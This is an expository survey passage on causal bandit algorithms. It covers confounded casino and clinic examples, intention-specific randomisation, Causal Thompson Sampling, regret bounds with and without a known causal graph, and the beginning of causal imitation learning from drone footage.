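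In simulations, four standard bandit algorithms did no better than the inspectors' random picks. Each algorithm estimates how often a machine wins when the algorithm itself selects it, P(win | do(machine)), which is 30% for both machines. Regret usually compares a learner with the best single arm, and by that measure the algorithms have none. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compare them with a player who knows D and B and wins 45% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.15 per round for as long as they play. Regret can be larger in other problems. If a machine always paid players who went against their inclination and never paid anyone else, an algorithm that ignored the inclination would have a regret of 0.5 per round.

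### Using the inclination as evidence

The gambler cannot measure D and B but can notice which machine they were about to play, and this reveals whether D and B are equal. If they were about to play machine 1, machine 2 would pay out 50% of the time if they are sober and 40% if drunk, so switching wins 45% of the time and staying wins 15%. If they were about to play machine 2, machine 1 would pay out 50% or 40% of the time, so switching again wins 45% of the time.

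An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the action a with the highest E(Y | do(a)), where Y is the reward. The regret decision criterion of Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl looks for the action with the highest

E(Y_a | X = x)

where x is the action the agent intends to take and Y_a is the reward that action a would bring. In the casino, these quantities are:

| Intended machine | Win rate on machine 1 | Win rate on machine 2 |
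|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

The best policy is always to play the other machine. Each column averages 30%, and the inspectors' experiment shows only these averages.

E(Y_a | X = x) is a counterfactual quantity because it combines the action an agent would have chosen with the result of a different one. Experiments cannot answer some counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it, because the answer requires two outcomes for the same person. But the casino question requires only an intention and one outcome, and an experimenter can record both.

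The procedure is called intention-specific randomisation. The experimenter interrupts the agent just before it acts, records the intended action, and then chooses the actual one by coin flip. After enough rounds, the experimenter can fill in the table above with the average reward for each pair of intended and actual actions. An ordinary randomised trial loses this information because it does not record the intention. People often waver before they act, but Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final intention.

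With two arms, there is a shortcut. The win rate of machine 1 under random play is an average over gamblers who intended to play it and gamblers who did not:

E(Y | do(1)) = E(Y₁ | X = 1) P(X = 1) + E(Y₁ | X = 2) P(X = 2)

The inspectors know that the left side is 0.30. Watching ordinary gamblers shows that E(Y₁ | X = 1) is 0.15 and that each machine attracts half of them, so the unknown term is (0.30 − 0.075)/0.5 = 0.45. The inspectors can therefore work out the winning rule by combining the two data sets, even though nobody recorded intentions during the experiment. With three machines, the same equation has two unknowns, so they would have to record intentions.

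An intention can be informative without changing the decision. In the example of the doctor who gave a harmful drug mainly to rich patients, the same calculation gives recovery rates of 62% with the drug and 72% without it for patients the doctor intended to treat, and 38% with it and 48% without it for the others. The intention reveals a good deal about a patient's wealth, but withholding the drug is better in both groups. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the intention is never worse than the best one that ignores it, and that the two are equally good if there is no hidden confounder. They can also be equally good when there is one, as in this example.

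### Causal Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm that explores through random draws. For each arm, it keeps a probability distribution over the arm's possible win rates, based on the wins and losses so far. In each round it draws one win rate from every distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the algorithm tries it again.

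Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl adapt this method to the casino. Their Causal Thompson Sampling keeps a separate distribution for each of the four pairs of intended and actual machines. Before play starts, it fills in two of them from records of ordinary gamblers. This works because someone who intends to play machine 1 and then plays it is doing what ordinary gamblers do, so E(Y₁ | X = 1) equals the recorded win rate for that machine. The algorithm then only has to learn what happens when it plays against the inclination. To speed this up, it shrinks the random draw for whichever machine currently looks worse. If the estimates are 45% and 15%, it multiplies the worse machine's draw by 1 − (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.7.

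The tests used 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds each, on the casino and on a second problem in which the machine with the higher win rate in the records has the lower one in the experiment. In that problem, ordinary gamblers win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, while random play wins 35% on machine 1 and 37.5% on machine 2. Going against the gambler's inclination is again the best strategy and wins 45% of the time.

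| Algorithm | Uses the inclination | Uses the records | Average regret, casino | Average regret, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | No | No | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Thompson sampling with the inclination as context | Yes | No | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The 150.5 almost exactly matches the expected loss of 0.15 per round. Most of the improvement comes from noting the inclination, which both other algorithms do. The rest comes from the records and the shrinking, and the experiment does not separate their effects. In the published NIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer asked why only the causal algorithm could use the records. The question is fair, since an algorithm that treats the inclination as context could also start from the records.

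### The contextual-bandit objection

The same reviewer also objected that if someone can measure a player's intention before play, the problem is just a contextual bandit. Another reviewer pointed out that the casino becomes an ordinary two-armed bandit if one renames the arms "follow the inclination" and "go against it". Any standard algorithm would then quickly learn to pull the second arm.

In their reply to NIPS, Bareinboim and colleagues agreed that contextual algorithms succeed when they treat the intention as context, and called this the essence of their proposal. They claimed credit for separating the intended action from the executed one, and for using that distinction to bring in existing records. They add that an intention differs from an ordinary context. A patient's age can be recorded no matter who makes the decision, but an intention is missing from the data when a randomiser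 chooses the action, unless someone records it first.

The objection is correct about the algorithms. Bareinboim and colleagues' version of the upper confidence bound algorithm runs a separate copy for each intended action, as it might for any other context. But the contextual-bandit formulation assumes that the context is already in the data, and intentions usually are not. Most logs record only the action taken. When people choose freely, they do what they intended, so the log covers only the outcomes of following their inclinations. Their intentions are missing from the log if an algorithm chooses for them.

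A third reviewer asked what happens if the intention is irrelevant. The learner then explores more than it needs to, because it learns about every arm separately for each intention. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to K√(T log T) for K arms and T rounds, compared with √(K T log T) for a learner that ignores intentions. With nine arms, the first bound is three times as large. The average regret per round still shrinks to zero as T grows.

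The casino example proves that a learner with unlimited, accurate experimental data can miss the best policy, and the simulations confirm that recording intentions fixes this. Neither shows how often the problem occurs elsewhere. The casino's owners chose the payouts to exploit their customers' habits, which makes the customers' inclinations unusually misleading. Bareinboim and colleagues call the situation "far from contrived" and cite research suggesting that people are often unaware of the reasons for their choices. That research supports only the claim that a hidden factor influences the choice. For the problem to arise, the same factor must also affect the outcome, strongly enough that the best action depends on the intention. The doctor's drug example meets every condition except the last. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would have to record people's intentions in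 real settings, randomise their actions, and check whether the best action differed between intentions.

### Starting an online learner from confounded records

Causal Thompson Sampling could use the casino's records because it tracked intentions. Many learners have old records but no access to anyone's intentions, and their goal is to find the best arm with as little experimentation as possible.

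Pooling the records with the learner's own experience can keep it from finding the better treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues test this on the clinic that chose treatments by age, where treatment 0 cures more patients than treatment 1 (40% against 30%) but looks worse in the records (0% against 37.5%). If the learner starts with 5,000 of these records, about 1,000 are failures of treatment 0. It would have to give treatment 0 to about 3,000 patients of its own just to raise that treatment's pooled cure rate to 30%, and the low average makes it choose treatment 0 less often. In the simulation, the bias lasted through all 10,000 rounds, while a learner that ignored the records soon found the better treatment.

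The records still contain some reliable information. The economist Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins derived limits on what an arm's true average reward can be, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The derivation divides the population into people who received arm x and people who did not:

E(Y | do(x)) = E(Y | x) P(x) + E(Y_x | not x) (1 − P(x))

The records supply every term except E(Y_x | not x), the average reward that x would have brought to the people who did not receive it. Setting this to 0 gives a lower bound, and setting it to 1 gives an upper bound:

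E(Y | x) P(x) ≤ E(Y | do(x)) ≤ E(Y | x) P(x) + 1 − P(x)

In the clinic, 80% of patients received treatment 1, and 37.5% of those recovered. The lower bound for treatment 1 is therefore 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3, and the upper bound is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. For treatment 0, the bounds are 0 and 0.8. Both intervals contain the true values of 0.3 and 0.4. The width of an interval is 1 − P(x), the share of patients who did not receive that treatment, so more records of the same kind do not narrow it.

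An online learner can use these intervals to limit its optimism. Bareinboim and colleagues adapt the upper confidence bound algorithm, which scores each arm by its observed average plus a bonus. They move any score outside the arm's interval to the nearest end. Suppose that in another version of the clinic, treatment 1 cures only 10% of patients. Its interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3, so its score cannot exceed 0.3. The score of treatment 0 starts at 0.8 and falls towards the true value of 0.4, which is above 0.3, so the learner almost never tries treatment 1.

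If treatment 1 cures 30%, its score can go as high as 0.5. The score of treatment 0 eventually drops below that, so the learner still has to compare the two treatments by experiment. In the simulations, as predicted, the learner settled on treatment 0 almost immediately in the 10% version and performed about as well as a learner without records in the 30% version. Pooling performed worst in both versions.

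The theoretical guarantees follow the same pattern. For two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, the regret of the ordinary algorithm after T rounds is at most

8 log(T)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

If the upper bound on the worse arm's reward is below the better arm's true reward, the first term disappears. Otherwise the guarantee stays the same. For the 10% version and 10,000 rounds, removing that term reduces the maximum from about 247 to about 1.3.

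However, the intervals can never rule out an arm before the learner has acted. An arm's upper bound is at least 1 − P(x), the share of recorded choices that went to the other arms, and any other arm's lower bound is at most its own share, so every pair of intervals overlaps or touches. The records can exclude an arm only once the learner knows that another arm's success rate is above the excluded arm's upper bound. If the best arm succeeds 40% of the time, people must have chosen the inferior arm on more than 60% of occasions for this to happen. The method therefore helps most when the people in the records usually chose badly. It does not help at all in the casino, because both intervals run from 0.075 to 0.575.

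Caution also slows learning when the records happen to be unconfounded, because pooling would then identify the best arm almost at once, while the intervals would be just as wide as before. A learner can check for confounding by comparing its own results with the recorded ones. In the clinic, a few dozen patients would be enough, since about 40% of those given treatment 0 would recover and the records contain no recoveries on that treatment.

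Sometimes the confounder is missing from the old records but visible to the new learner. Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, give the example of chemotherapy records from which privacy rules have removed patients' social and economic circumstances. They assume that the average reward of each action is a weighted sum of the patient's features. Suppose there is one recorded feature, with weight w₁, and one missing feature, with weight w₂. A regression on the records gives the wrong weight for the recorded feature, but the error has a known form:

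recorded weight = w₁ + c·w₂

Here c describes how the missing feature varies with the recorded one among patients who received that treatment. The learner cannot get c from the records, but it can estimate c online, for instance by asking the original physicians what they would prescribe to new patients. With that estimate, the learner can use the equation to calculate either weight from the other. In general, if the records contain L of the d features, they reduce the number of unknown weights per action from d to d − L. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this lowers the bound on regret.

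### Decisions in sequence

Consulting an intention also helps in problems with many steps. In the shop example from the proofs about recorded behaviour, a manager knows whether each day is ordinary or unusual, while a learner sees only the stock. Alone, the learner can earn at most 8.2, while the manager earns 9. If the learner can see the manager's intended order before it takes effect, it can compare that order with the stock to tell what kind of day it is, and it can earn 9 by following the manager.

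The manager's intention can be useful even if the manager is incompetent, because it depends on the hidden variable in a consistent way. With the probabilities that Bareinboim and colleagues published, the manager always decides wrongly and earns 1. A learner that reverses every intended order earns 9, which is still more than the 8.2 it could earn by looking at the stock alone.

To plan with intentions, the learner treats the current state s and the intended action i as a single, larger state. The value of executing action x, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

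Q(s, i, x) = R(s, i, x) + γ Σ P(s′, i′ | s, i, do(x)) · max Q(s′, i′, x′)

where R is the average reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and next intentions i′, and the maximum is over the next action x′. Standard planning methods can solve this equation. If the learner does not know the probabilities, it can estimate them by recording each intention and then trying different actions. Bareinboim and colleagues adapt an existing online algorithm to do this and run it on the shop for 5,000 episodes of ten days. Its average loss shrank towards zero. The original algorithm, which ignores intentions, cannot avoid losing 0.08 per day, the difference between 0.90 and 0.82.

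A world model trained on random orders in the shop could have perfect interventional accuracy, and the best plan found with it would still be worth only 8.2. Its predictions would be correct averages over ordinary and unusual days, but the best action depends on which kind of day it is, and planning without that information loses the other 0.8. Adding the intended action as an input would solve the problem if the intention came from a source with information the model lacks, such as an experienced operator or a second controller with different sensors. The intended action would add no information if a program computed it from the same history that the model already reads.

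### Overriding people or leaving them to decide

A system that relies on a person's intentions has to keep that person involved. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy (running without human input) and optimality. They propose a hybrid policy that decides at each step, from the state alone, whether to consult the person, and may do so at most a fraction δ of the time. A self-driving car, for example, might ask for the driver's judgement during at most 10% of a journey.

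In the shop, consulting the manager raises the day's expected profit from 0.82 to 0.90, whatever the stock. A policy with limit δ can therefore earn about 8.2 + 0.8δ, which is 8.28 for a limit of 10% and 8.92 for a limit of 90%. The simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues show the same steady increase. If the person's information matters more in some states than in others, a good hybrid policy would use its limited consultations in the states where it matters most. Finding such a policy is harder than ordinary planning because the system must decide whether to ask before it knows the answer.

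Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that human intuition should stay "in the loop" as long as it draws on information about the task. The doctor's drug is a counterexample, because the doctor's intention carries information about the patient but never changes the best decision. The method also assumes that people keep forming their intentions in the same way once they learn that the system may reverse them. A gambler who knows that the system always switches machines could start naming the machine they do not want, and the learned rule would then fail.

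Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, point out that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, so data on what happens when people act against their intentions may not exist. They study a learner that can only recommend a treatment and then see whether the patient takes it. Compliance partly reveals the hidden differences between patients, but it can mislead. Suppose a treatment harms everyone slightly, rich, healthy patients always take it, and poor, less healthy patients take it only when it is recommended. A learner that judges the treatment by the health of those who took it may then recommend it. In the paper's numerical example, this happens if more than a quarter of patients are rich.

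Della Penna and colleagues therefore run three learners side by side. The first evaluates the treatment it recommended, the second evaluates the treatment the patient took, and the third uses only cases in which the two agree. A fourth bandit algorithm learns which of the three to follow. Because the first learner ignores compliance, the combination still has guaranteed sublinear regret. In simulations based on data from the International Stroke Trial, the combination achieved 9.2 more survivals than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance.

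## Regret bounds for bandits with a causal graph

In the casino and clinic examples, the learner made a single choice per round: which machine to play, or which treatment to give. Often a learner can act on several variables that affect one another. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) gives the example of a farmer whose harvest depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture, each of which can be low or high. Each season the farmer can control at most one of them, for instance with heat lamps, fertiliser or irrigation. That makes seven arms: two settings for each variable, plus leaving the field alone, written do(). At the end of the season the farmer sees the harvest and the values of all three variables.

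This is a causal bandit, in which each arm is an intervention on some set of variables and a causal graph links those variables to the reward. Unlike the context in a contextual bandit, the farmer's extra information arrives only after the choice, but the farmer can still use it to learn about the other arms.

### How one pull informs about other arms

An ordinary bandit algorithm treats the arms as unrelated. If the farmer has 120 seasons and divides them among the six interventions, each estimate rests on 20 seasons. But in the farmer's graph the only arrows run from the three variables to the harvest, so there are no back-door paths, and seeing a wet season is as good as causing one:

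P(good harvest | do(wet)) = P(good harvest | wet)

Suppose each variable is high in half of all seasons. If the farmer leaves the field alone for 120 seasons, about 60 will be wet, 60 dry, 60 hot and so on. Each season counts towards three arms, so each estimate uses about 60 seasons instead of 20.

This fails for values that rarely occur. If only one season in 40 is wet, the farmer will see about three wet seasons and has to irrigate to learn more. The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues therefore does nothing for half its rounds, then uses the other half to try the interventions whose values seldom came up. The problem's difficulty depends on m, the smallest whole number τ ≥ 2 for which at most τ variables have a value with probability below 1/τ. It ranges from 2, when all N variables are evenly balanced, to N, when every variable stays at one value until someone sets it.

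The measure here is simple regret, the gap in average reward between the best arm and the arm the learner recommends after T rounds. It suits a farmer who experiments for a fixed number of seasons and then settles on one method. Lattimore and colleagues prove that their algorithm's simple regret is at most of order √(m/T), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can improve on √(m/T) in the worst case. An algorithm that ignores the graph cannot do better than √(N/T). With 50 balanced variables, using the graph cuts regret to about a fifth, so the same accuracy takes about 1/25 as many rounds. In their simulations the advantage shrank as m grew, and for large m the ordinary algorithm did better. The ordinary algorithm drops poor arms early, whereas the causal algorithm ignores rewards when choosing what to test.

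In other graphs, observing without intervening may be the wrong experiment. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y where each X copies the one before it and X₁ is naturally 0, observation never shows a 1. Setting X₁ to 1 turns on all three, so a single pull gives a reward sample for do(X₁ = 1), do(X₂ = 1) and do(X₃ = 1). For general graphs, Lattimore and colleagues sample from a mix of the arms and reweight each result by how likely each arm was to produce the observed values of the reward's direct causes, much as inverse propensity weighting does. Their method needs those probabilities in advance, which is a strong requirement. *Learning Good Interventions in Causal Graphs via Covering* (Sawarni, Madhavan and colleagues, 2023) lowered the best regret guarantee for graphs of N binary variables with few direct causes each from N/√T to √(N/T), a tenfold improvement with 100 variables. It also extended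 the approach to graphs with unobserved variables.

Observing also usually costs less than intervening. *Confounded Budgeted Causal Bandits* (Jamshidi, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2024) gives each arm its own cost and allows hidden confounders. Its learner can still use observations to estimate an intervention's effect, provided the effect is identifiable. One sufficient condition is that no path of two-headed arrows connects the intervened variable to any of its children.

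### Where to intervene

It might seem safest to control everything one can. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, show that with a hidden confounder this can rule out the best option for good. In their example U is a hidden fair coin, and ⊕ is the "exclusive or" from the shop example:

- Z ← 1 − U
- X ← Z
- Y ← X ⊕ U

If the learner does nothing, X is always the opposite of U, so Y is always 1. If the learner sets X to either value, X matches U half the time and the average reward falls to 0.5. Setting Z, or both X and Z, has the same effect. The undisturbed system carries information about U from Z to X, as the shop's manager did, and any intervention stops this. A learner that always sets every variable therefore loses an average of 0.5 per round compared with doing nothing, however long it plays.

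The same graph, Z → X → Y with a two-headed arrow between Z and Y, also fits systems in which acting is best. Suppose that Z copies U, X copies Z 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise, and Y is 1 if X or U is 1. The best average rewards in the two systems are:

| Action | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Set Z | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Set X | 0.50 | 1.00 |
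| Set X and Z | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A learner that has only the graph cannot determine which system it is in, but it can still discard some arms. Lee and Bareinboim do this in two steps, the first of which keeps only minimal intervention sets. A set of variables is minimal if intervening on no smaller part of it gives the same average reward under every set of equations that fits the graph. The pair {X, Z} is not minimal, because once X is fixed, Z can no longer affect Y. That leaves {X}, {Z} and the empty set, which means not intervening.

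A minimal set is possibly optimal if its best setting beats the best setting of every other minimal set in at least one system that fits the graph. The table shows that doing nothing and {X} both qualify. {Z} never does. Setting Z cuts its tie to U, so the reward for setting Z is a weighted average of the rewards for setting X:

E[Y | do(z)] = Σ_x P(x | do(z)) · E[Y | do(x)]

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best setting of X is always at least as good as the average. With binary variables, the number of arms falls from nine to five in the first step and to three in the second.

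A mechanical procedure finds possibly optimal sets in larger graphs. It keeps only the reward and the variables that can affect it, and starts a "territory" containing the reward alone. It adds every variable that a two-headed arrow joins to the territory, then every variable that those affect, and repeats until nothing changes. The direct causes just outside the territory form a possibly optimal set. In the example, the territory grows from Y to include Z and then X. Nothing remains outside, so the procedure returns the empty set. Checking {X} means deleting the arrows into X and starting again. Z can no longer affect Y, so the territory is Y alone and the procedure returns {X}, which confirms that {X} is possibly optimal. The same check on {Z} also returns {X}, so {Z} is not possibly optimal. If no hidden variable links the reward to anything upstream of it, the only possibly optimal set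 consists of the reward's direct causes, so the intuition to control whatever is closest to the reward is correct in that case.

Lee and Bareinboim tested four ways of choosing the arms, with Thompson sampling on top of each. The results for two confounded graphs were:

| Arms allowed | Smaller graph: arms | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Larger graph: arms | Regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
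| Possibly optimal sets | 4 | 16.1 | 16 | 91.4 |
| Minimal sets | 5 | 21.4 | 75 | 472.4 |
| Every combination | 9 | 42.9 | 243 | 1,469.0 |
| All variables at once | 4 | 272.1 | 32 | 2,784.8 |

The learners that always set every variable never played the best arm, because it was not among their options. Lee and Bareinboim chose systems in which this would happen. In a third test, without confounders, setting every variable did find the best arm, though more slowly than setting only the direct causes. Trying every combination is also a problem more generally. On the larger graph, regret rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of inferior arms. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (2019) gives a lower bound that explains why this approach does so badly.

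### Rules that respond to observations, and several rewards at once

All of these arms fix a variable at a constant. A conditional intervention instead chooses the value after observing other variables, as a doctor might choose a dose after seeing test results. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies these interventions for a learner that can act on only one variable, with a known graph and no hidden confounders. Its algorithm finds the smallest set of variables guaranteed to include the best one to act on, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

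In their comparison, X is always at least as good a target as W if every directed path from W to the reward runs through X, because a rule for X can then reproduce whatever a rule for W could achieve. If W affects the reward along two separate paths, a variable on only one of those paths cannot replace it. Suppose a crop needs both water and fertiliser, and a single pump supplies both. A farmer limited to one action may do best by switching on the pump, although water and fertiliser are the direct causes.

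*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) studies problems with more than one reward. It looks for Pareto-optimal interventions, meaning that no alternative does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. In one example with two rewards, setting X to 0 earns (0, 1), setting it to 1 earns (0.5, 0), and doing nothing earns (0.25, 0.25). Neither setting alone beats doing nothing on both rewards, but setting X to 0 a third of the time and to 1 otherwise does, because it earns a third on each reward on average. Elahi and colleagues therefore compare each arm with random mixtures of the others. In all 50 runs of this example, their algorithm eliminated the do-nothing arm, after about 12,900 rounds on average. A version that compared arms only in pairs never eliminated it and had almost twice the regret.

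They also give an exact graphical test for which sets can be Pareto-optimal. It corrects a 2025 criterion by Bhatija and colleagues, which sometimes admitted sets that are not optimal in any system that fits the graph.

### Learning without being given the graph

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the graph from the start, which is rarely realistic. Several results show that a learner needs much less than the full graph, so it doesn't have to learn the whole graph before exploiting it.

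Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure*, consider tree-shaped graphs in which one unknown variable directly causes the reward. Their algorithm starts from the undirected tree, which can be learned from observational data. At each step it acts on a variable near the middle of what remains of the tree and checks whether the reward changes, which rules out a large part of the tree. With n variables of K values each, ordinary algorithms have regret of order √(nKT). For the tree algorithm, the part of the regret that grows with T is of order √(KT), and the part due to the search grows with the square of log n. The guarantee assumes no hidden confounders and no arbitrarily small effects. Lu and colleagues prove that without a minimum effect size, no algorithm can improve on order √(nKT) in the worst case.

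*Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) does not assume that the graph is a tree. Its algorithm picks a variable at random, changes it and checks whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward's direct cause is that variable or one downstream of it. If not, the algorithm discards the variable and everything downstream. The paper derives the exact expected number of variables the algorithm has to act on and proves that no algorithm needs fewer. For a chain of 100 variables with the reward's cause in the middle, the formula gives nine.

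*Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) shows that finding the reward's direct causes is not enough when there are hidden confounders. In its example, X₁ and the hidden confounder U are fair coin flips, X₂ is X₁ ⊕ U, and the reward is X₂ ⊕ U. U cancels, so the reward equals X₁. Setting X₁ to 1 therefore always earns 1, while setting the direct cause X₂ to either value earns 0.5 on average.

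They prove that the learner must detect every hidden confounder between the reward and the variables upstream of it. If it misses one, it may discard the best arm and have regret proportional to T. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, a learner that missed the confounder between Z and Y would conclude that only X was worth setting, and in the first system it would lose 0.5 per round. Some confounders between other variables make no difference, and the learner can skip those. With ten variables upstream of the reward, it has to test between 10 and 55 pairs, depending on the graph. To test a pair, the learner holds the other direct causes of both variables fixed and compares setting the first variable with merely observing it at the same value. If the two lead to different predictions for the second variable, the pair has a hidden confounder.

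### When identifying causes costs reward

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, question the strategy of finding the reward's direct causes first. They assume that there are no hidden variables and that the agent sets up to m variables to chosen values each round. (This m is unrelated to the one in the farmer's problem.) They make no assumptions about the probability distributions.

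The paper's first theorem uses a construction like this one. Ten switches are off by default, and the agent can set two per round. Switches A and B directly cause the reward, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. When both are on, they also turn on the other eight. An agent that turns on A and B gets the full reward, but it sees all ten switches on, so it can't tell whether the reward depends on A and B or on, say, C and D. To rule out C and D, it must turn on only those two and give up the reward for that round.

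In such systems, the actions that earn reward and the actions that reveal the causes do not overlap. If an agent's chance of identifying the wrong causes falls as fast as exp(−T^α), its worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as T^α. Trying all actions equally often achieves the fastest of these rates, α = 1, but any agent that matches it has worst-case regret proportional to T.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues call this construction "intentionally degenerate". If switch C sometimes turned off by itself, the agent would observe that the reward stayed at 1 and learn that C did not affect the reward, without having to test it. The theorem shows that the two aims can conflict, but not that they usually do.

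Their second set of results gives the size of the regret. Suppose there are n variables with ℓ values each, and the agent knows that the reward has k direct causes but not which they are. If it can set at least k variables at once, its worst-case regret is of order

√(T · ℓᵏ · C(n, k) / C(m, k))

up to logarithmic factors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. (The matching lower bound needs ℓ to be at least proportional to k.) A very simple algorithm achieves this. It draws a random sample of arms that each set m variables, then runs the upper confidence bound algorithm on the sample. Many arms are equally good, because any arm that gives the direct causes their best values is optimal whatever it does to the rest. With eight variables of three values, one direct cause and six variables set per round, there are 20,412 arms, and a quarter of them are optimal. For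 10,000 rounds the algorithm samples about 18, and the chance that it misses every optimal arm is below 1%.

The lower bound holds even for an agent that knows the whole graph among the non-reward variables, so in the worst case that knowledge does not help. Knowing the direct causes of the reward can still help. With 100 variables, two direct causes and ten variables set per round, it would cut the bound by a factor of about ten. But if the agent can set all the variables at once, the regret is of order √(T · ℓᵏ) whether or not it knows the causes. An agent that doesn't know the number of direct causes cannot match these rates for every possible number, though an adaptive version of the algorithm comes close to the best available compromise.

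This is consistent with the gains Lattimore and colleagues report. The farmer in their example benefits from the graph because the weather varies without intervention. The newer lower bounds also cover systems in which variables stay fixed unless someone intervenes. If the farmer's system were like that, m would equal N and the graph would give no advantage there either.

The assumption of no hidden variables matters more. Without hidden variables, some optimal action always sets as many variables as the agent is allowed to set, and the algorithm relies on this. That property fails in the first X and Z system, where setting both variables earns 0.5 and doing nothing earns 1. Randomly sampling full interventions there would lose half the reward forever, whereas a learner that accounted for the hidden link would keep "do nothing" as one of its arms.

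In simulations with random graphs of eight variables and one direct cause, the new algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of either Konobeev and colleagues' search or an ordinary bandit algorithm. But the tested versions included steps that the theory does not describe. The version given the number of direct causes also counted each reward towards every other arm whose settings matched the observed values. This treats observed values as if they had been set by intervention, which Shahverdikondori and colleagues acknowledge can cause high regret in some systems. The version not given the number reused data from its earlier stages and, after the first stage, picked the arms with the best averages so far instead of drawing them at random. The ordinary algorithm had neither addition, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from skipping the search for causes.

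### Finding the best arm through what follows the action

Sometimes a learner sees an intermediate step through which its action affects the reward. Abouei, Shahverdikondori and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution*, call this step the post-action context. In their example, the learner picks a doctor for each patient, sees which treatment the doctor prescribes, and then sees whether the patient recovers. A doctor's success rate is

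Σ_z P(treatment z | doctor) · E[recovery | treatment z]

If two treatments have recovery rates of 70% and 40%, a doctor who prescribes the better one to 80% of patients has a success rate of 64%, and a doctor who prescribes it to 30% has a success rate of 49%. Each treatment's recovery rate is the same whichever doctor prescribes it, so the learner can pool data from every patient who received that treatment. Earlier work assumed that the learner knew each doctor's prescribing habits, but here it has to learn them too.

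The aim is to identify the best doctor with an error probability of at most δ, using as few patients as possible. Abouei and colleagues prove that, for small δ, any method that does this needs at least about T* · log(1/δ) patients on average. T* is larger when a small change in the habits or the recovery rates would make a different doctor the best. Their algorithm reaches this minimum as δ shrinks if it can solve a difficult optimisation problem. They also offer an easier approximation to that problem.

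The result holds even if a hidden confounder affects both action and reward, as when sicker patients seek out a particular doctor, because the learner assigns the doctors itself. It assumes, however, that no hidden confounder affects both treatment and recovery. A doctor who gave a drug mainly to rich patients would break this assumption if wealth also improved recovery. That doctor's patients on the drug would then recover more often than another doctor's patients on the same drug, and pooling them would give the wrong recovery rates, even though the learner had assigned the doctors.

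### What the bounds leave open

A regret bound is a proven limit on how much reward an algorithm loses in the worst case while it learns, if certain assumptions hold. An upper bound is the most that a particular algorithm can lose, and a lower bound is the least that any algorithm must lose. Neither is a good guide to typical performance. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) calls its own worst-case bound a "safety-net guarantee" because the gains from sharing data between arms depend on the particular system.

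The orders of growth can also hide very large constants. On a tree of 100 binary variables, each with at most three neighbours, Lu and colleagues' formula allows about 2.2 million rounds for the search alone if the smallest effects are 0.1 and the permitted error is 5%. Their algorithm beats an ordinary bandit when T is large enough, but 120 seasons would be too few for a farmer to benefit. Jamshidi and colleagues also report errors in the proofs of two earlier papers that undermine the bounds claimed there.

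A learner with one fixed reward should look for the few causal facts that determine which arms to keep, above all any hidden link between the reward and the variables upstream of it. Recovering the rest of the graph can waste rounds. But regret measures performance only on that one reward. The agent with ten switches could earn the maximum reward forever without finding out that C and D do nothing, and if the task changed to turning on a lamp wired to C alone, it would not know from its past success which switch to use.

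## Proofs about when a better-informed expert can be imitated

A bandit algorithm observes the reward of every arm it pulls, so it can detect and correct bad choices. An imitator usually observes no rewards and can only try to match the expert's performance by copying the expert's actions. This can fail badly if the expert reacted to something missing from the recordings.

### The hidden tail light

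Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a driving program that learns from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars (Z) and whether the driver accelerates (X). It does not show the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver watches, or the reward (Y). Each variable is 0 or 1. Z and the noise term U are independent fair coin flips, ⊕ is "exclusive or" as before, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1:

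- L ← Z ⊕ U
- X ← Z ⊕ ¬L
- Y ← X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

When we substitute the driver's rule into the last line, Z and L each appear twice and cancel. This leaves Y = 1, so the driver always succeeds.

Substituting the first line into the second gives X = ¬U. The driver in the footage therefore accelerates half the time, whatever the value of Z, and a perfect clone does the same by flipping a coin. The clone's reward is X ⊕ U, and its coin flips are independent of U, so it earns 0.5 on average. Any other policy based on Z also earns 0.5 on average, because Z is independent of U.

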